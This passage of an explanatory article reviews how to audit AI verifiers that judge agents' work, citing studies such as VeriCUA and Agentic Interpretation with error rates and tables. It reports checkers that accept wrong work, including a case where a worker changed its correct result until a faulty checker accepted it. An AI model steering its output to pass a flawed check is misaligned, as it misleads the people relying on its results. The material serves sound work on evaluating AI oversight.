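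A model can also read failing tests and decide which are false alarms, as *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes. The judges were tested on 600 failures. Over 98% of those they dismissed most confidently were false alarms, and using the judges cut human review by about 70%. If the 70% applies to these 600 failures, the judges may have dismissed up to eight real problems. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the 600 were real problems.

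Narrow questions also help. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses a model judge only where automatic checks aren't enough, and has the judge answer specific questions, such as whether a screenshot of a rebuilt game shows the same map layout as the original. It doesn't ask whether the work looks right in general, because that question doesn't separate correct work from nearly correct work.

### Let the verifier abstain

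After inspecting the machine, *VeriCUA* accepts a requirement as met only if it finds lasting evidence, such as a saved file or a database record. The worker's own report doesn't count. It marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks refute it. If no requirement has failed but at least one remains unresolved, it abstains.

The table compares it with a model that judges the final screenshot. The false-accept rates count every abstention as a rejection.

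| Benchmark | Screenshot judge, false accepts | *VeriCUA*, false accepts | Attempts *VeriCUA* decided | Accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The false-accept rate fell by half or more on all three, but 18% to 30% of attempts remain undecided and still have to be resolved. If the system rejects them all, it also rejects some correct work. On ScienceBoard, *VeriCUA* accepted only 60% of the correct attempts. The samples are also small. One AndroidWorld comparison had three false accepts among 41 wrong attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 18%.

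*VeriCUA* abstained less when it had access to more evidence. It decided 45% of the AndroidWorld attempts when it could see only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases, with three false accepts in each case. An audit of a verifier that abstains should therefore report how often it decides as well as its errors on the cases it decides, since a verifier could look excellent by deciding only the easy ones. *VeriCUA* also used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per attempt, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a checker that a model writes and runs once.

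### Let fixed rules decide whether the evidence is enough

In *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed program makes the final decision instead of the model. The model reads a patch and the tests, without running them, and records how it predicts each selected test will behave. The program checks that every required record exists and cites a real line of code. It blocks acceptance if any record predicts a failure or if the model hasn't accounted for the tests it didn't trace.

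He and colleagues tried this on 128 patches, half of them wrong. Their published scores imply roughly these counts:

| Model | Wrong patches rejected, of 64 | Correct patches rejected, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 alone | 10 | 4 |
| GLM-5 with fixed rules | 28 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 29 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with fixed rules | 35 | 9 |

The rules helped GLM-5 a lot, but it still failed to reject more than half of the wrong patches. The difference for Claude Opus 4.8 was so small that He and colleagues claim no effect. They ran the method three times but each model alone only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

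The rules make the decision repeatable once the evidence is recorded. When He and colleagues shuffled the order of saved records, the verdict never changed. But the program checks only that a cited line exists, not that the model interpreted it correctly, and a new run may collect different evidence.

The rules are much stronger when they require an observed failure. In another trial, the model had to supply a program that triggered a suspected crash, and the fixed checking program ran it to see whether the crash occurred at the right place. Across 142 pairs of faulty and repaired code samples, this method confirmed all 142 faults and no false ones. By the earlier formula, the rate of false confirmations is below about 2% for similar cases. Like any search for counterexamples, though, the method gives better grounds for rejecting work than for accepting it.

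### Does the check still work when the starting state changes?

A saved checker can pass an audit and then fail because the data have changed. In one task that Ning and colleagues used, a worker must reassign a garden plot and keep its initial status. The status was Active when a DeepSeek model wrote the checker, and the model hard-coded that value instead of having the checker read the status at the start of each run. When the plot was initially Dormant, the checker rejected the correct result and accepted one in which the worker had changed the status to Active.

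Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote 96 checkers for 48 such tasks. In the original state, 89 of Flash's checkers and 83 of Pro's gave the right verdict on every test result. After a relevant change to the starting data, 83 of Flash's 89 and 80 of Pro's 83 still did, so testing only in the original state would have missed nine failures. A useful extra test is to replay an answer that was correct before the change but is now wrong. Flash's checkers accepted 6 of 96 such answers, and Pro's accepted 5.

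These errors affected what users would have received. Ning and colleagues attached Pro's checkers to 44 worker runs and resumed each run from two saved points. The system delivered a correct result from both points in 32 of the 33 runs where the checker had made no errors on the changed state, compared with 1 of the 11 runs where it had made at least one. In one run, the checker rejected a correct assignment to the current team, the worker then moved two items to the old team, and the checker accepted the result.

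Ning and colleagues also ran the worker without a verifier and told it twice to continue checking its work. Starting from partly finished work, it delivered correct results in 42 of 44 runs, compared with 33 of 44 with verifiers. An audit should include a simple alternative like this, because a verifier can have low error rates and still not improve the results.

### When to repeat the audit

A verifier should be tested again when the model whose work it judges changes. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models judged answers from 15 models and generally caught fewer of the wrong answers as the models writing them got stronger. Weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting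 17% as the model writing them improved. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that error rates measured on one model's work apply to another's.

A verifier should be tested again after its model or prompt changes. A provider may update the model behind a verifier, and a newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. *VeriCUA* reports that when an older judging method was moved from a small Gemini model to a larger one, its average accuracy on correct and wrong attempts fell from 62.5% to 58.4% on the hardest cases. The prompt can matter even more, as Jin and Chen found with GPT-4o.

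**A verifier should be tested again after the task mix changes.** *Checking the Checkers* also cites a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. If a team starts sending harder requests, the same verifier could reject many more correct answers from the same worker.

Repeating the test takes little work when only the verifier or its prompt has changed, because the team can run the new version on outputs it has already labelled, keeping back some that nobody used to adjust the prompt. A new worker or a new kind of task requires new outputs and new labels.
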